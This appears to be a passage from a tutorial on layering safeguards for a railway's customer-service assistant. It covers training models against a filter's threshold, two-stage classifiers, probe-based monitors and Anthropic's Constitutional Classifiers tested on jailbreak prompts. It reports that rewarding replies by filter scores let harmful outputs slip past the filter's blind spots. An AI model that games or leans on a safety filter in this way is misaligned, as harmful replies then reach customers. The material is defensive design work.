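| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 → 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 → 0.04 | +0.03 |
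| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 → 0.03 | −0.05 |

The replies' scores moved away from the threshold. On prompts meant to get around safety training, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's replies scoring between 0.1 and 0.9 fell from 13% to 3%.

The experiment used small models, replies of at most 96 tokens and a model as the judge, so the results may not carry over to a large assistant that writes long answers. Ball and Haupt mainly compared their method with the original models. They argued that a model trained only to avoid the filter drifts towards the threshold, but they did not train one to test this. When they compared their method with training on *u* alone, the results were mixed, so the usefulness reward may account for part of the improvement.

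The method also depends on a good filter. In a version that rewarded only distance from the threshold, training Qwen2.5-7B with the smaller ShieldGemma as the filter reduced its helpfulness score from 2.99 to 2.10, while training with Llama Guard 2 barely changed it. In another version, Ball and Haupt rewarded clearly unsafe replies to unsafe prompts, expecting the filter to block them. Harm rose for three of the four models, partly because the filter missed some of these replies. A model trained this way would be especially dangerous if the filter stopped working and let replies through unchecked.

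Ball and Haupt leave open what happens if the filter changes after training. This matters to anyone who uses a hosted API, because the vendor may replace the classifier. The railway could avoid the problem by training its assistant on examples that people have chosen and keeping the filter's scores out of the reward. It should also have people judge the result, since the filter's scores won't show what the filter misses.

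### Two-stage classifiers

When two filters check the same reply, the application can block it if either one flags it or only if both do. Suppose each filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent:

| Block the reply if | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| either filter flags it | 99% | 1.99% |
| both filters flag it | 81% | 0.01% |

Both arrangements work less well when the filters make the same mistakes. The first catches fewer than 99% of bad replies if the filters miss the same ones, and the second wrongly blocks more than 0.01% of acceptable replies if the filters flag the same ones.

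A two-stage classifier usually works like the second row. A fast first stage checks everything, and a slower second stage checks only what the first flags. Developers can set a low threshold for flagging in the first stage because a flag alone does not block anything. If the first stage has 99% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and the second stage is one of the filters above, the system catches 89% of toxic replies and wrongly blocks 0.1% of acceptable ones. The second stage processes only about a tenth of the traffic.

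Anthropic has published results for a safety-trained model combined with classifiers that target dangerous knowledge, such as how to make chemical weapons, rather than toxicity. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, for which Anthropic trained input and output classifiers on model-written examples based on a list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 generated prompts designed to get around safeguards. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added.

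The classifiers thus stopped about 95% of the prompts that had got past the model's own safety training. The railway needs this kind of measurement for its filter. The classifiers also increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report on later versions. The final one starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers the main model computes while writing. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads both sides of the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

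| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of all queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage. In adversarial testing, people found one serious failure of the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. One failure is too few to estimate a precise rate, but the result is encouraging.

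Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computing and an 87% drop in the refusal rate. The 87% figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-point rise reported for the first version. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the new rate is about a third lower. The two-stage system without a probe refused slightly fewer queries than the final system.

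The probe and the separate classifier gave less similar scores than two separate classifiers did, which may explain why they worked well together. But a probe may not fail independently of the model's own refusals. Mishra and colleagues found that probes reading the model just before it replied caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's refusals at the same false alarm rate, but the extra prompts they caught tended to be ones the model was already close to refusing.

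A railway that rents a model without access to its internal activations cannot install a probe. It could still use a moderation API as the first stage and a guard model that applies a written policy as the second.

### Assigning each error to a safeguard

The railway can decide how to handle each kind of error by asking these questions in order. Ghanem similarly prefers fixed checks wherever they cover the problem, and considers how serious and reversible an action is when deciding whether a person should approve it.

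1. Can ordinary code determine whether the output is right? If so, use a rule.
2. Does the answer depend on a document? If so, use a fact check against the current version.
3. Can someone recognise the error from the text alone? If so, use a moderation API, or a policy-reading guard model if the API has no suitable category.
4. Does the error keep coming back, or does blocking it leave customers without an answer they need? If so, add training and keep the check.
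5. Would a wrong decision do serious harm that is hard to undo, and does it depend on context that the checks lack? If so, leave the decision to a person.

Here is how the railway might handle four errors:

| Error | Main safeguard | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tries to refund €80 for a €60 ticket. | A rule, run before the payment, that caps refunds at the ticket price | A member of staff approves any exception. |
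| "You can get a refund even if you cancel after departure." | A fact check against the refund terms | The customer gets a link to the terms. |
| The assistant often answers complaints with remarks such as "Perhaps an adult could read the timetable to you." | Training on calm answers to complaints | A moderation API checks the replies. |
| The system proposes to close a customer's account because her message contains a slur. | A person who reads the whole conversation | The account stays open until then. |

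For the third error, the railway could collect complaints that the assistant answered sarcastically and have its staff write better answers. After training the model on these answers, it should test the assistant on new complaints and measure how many of the remaining sarcastic replies the API catches. If the railway cannot fine-tune the model, it can use a guard model with a policy against condescension and have the assistant redraft any reply the guard flags.

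In the fourth case, the API can flag the message, but the customer may be quoting what a conductor called her. Wrongly closing her account could also stop her from claiming a refund in time.

The railway should then run all the safeguards on the same labelled conversations and record which ones catch each error. If a filter catches nothing that the others miss, removing it would reduce delays and over-blocking. Before doing so, the railway should check whether it needs that filter as a fallback when another one is down.
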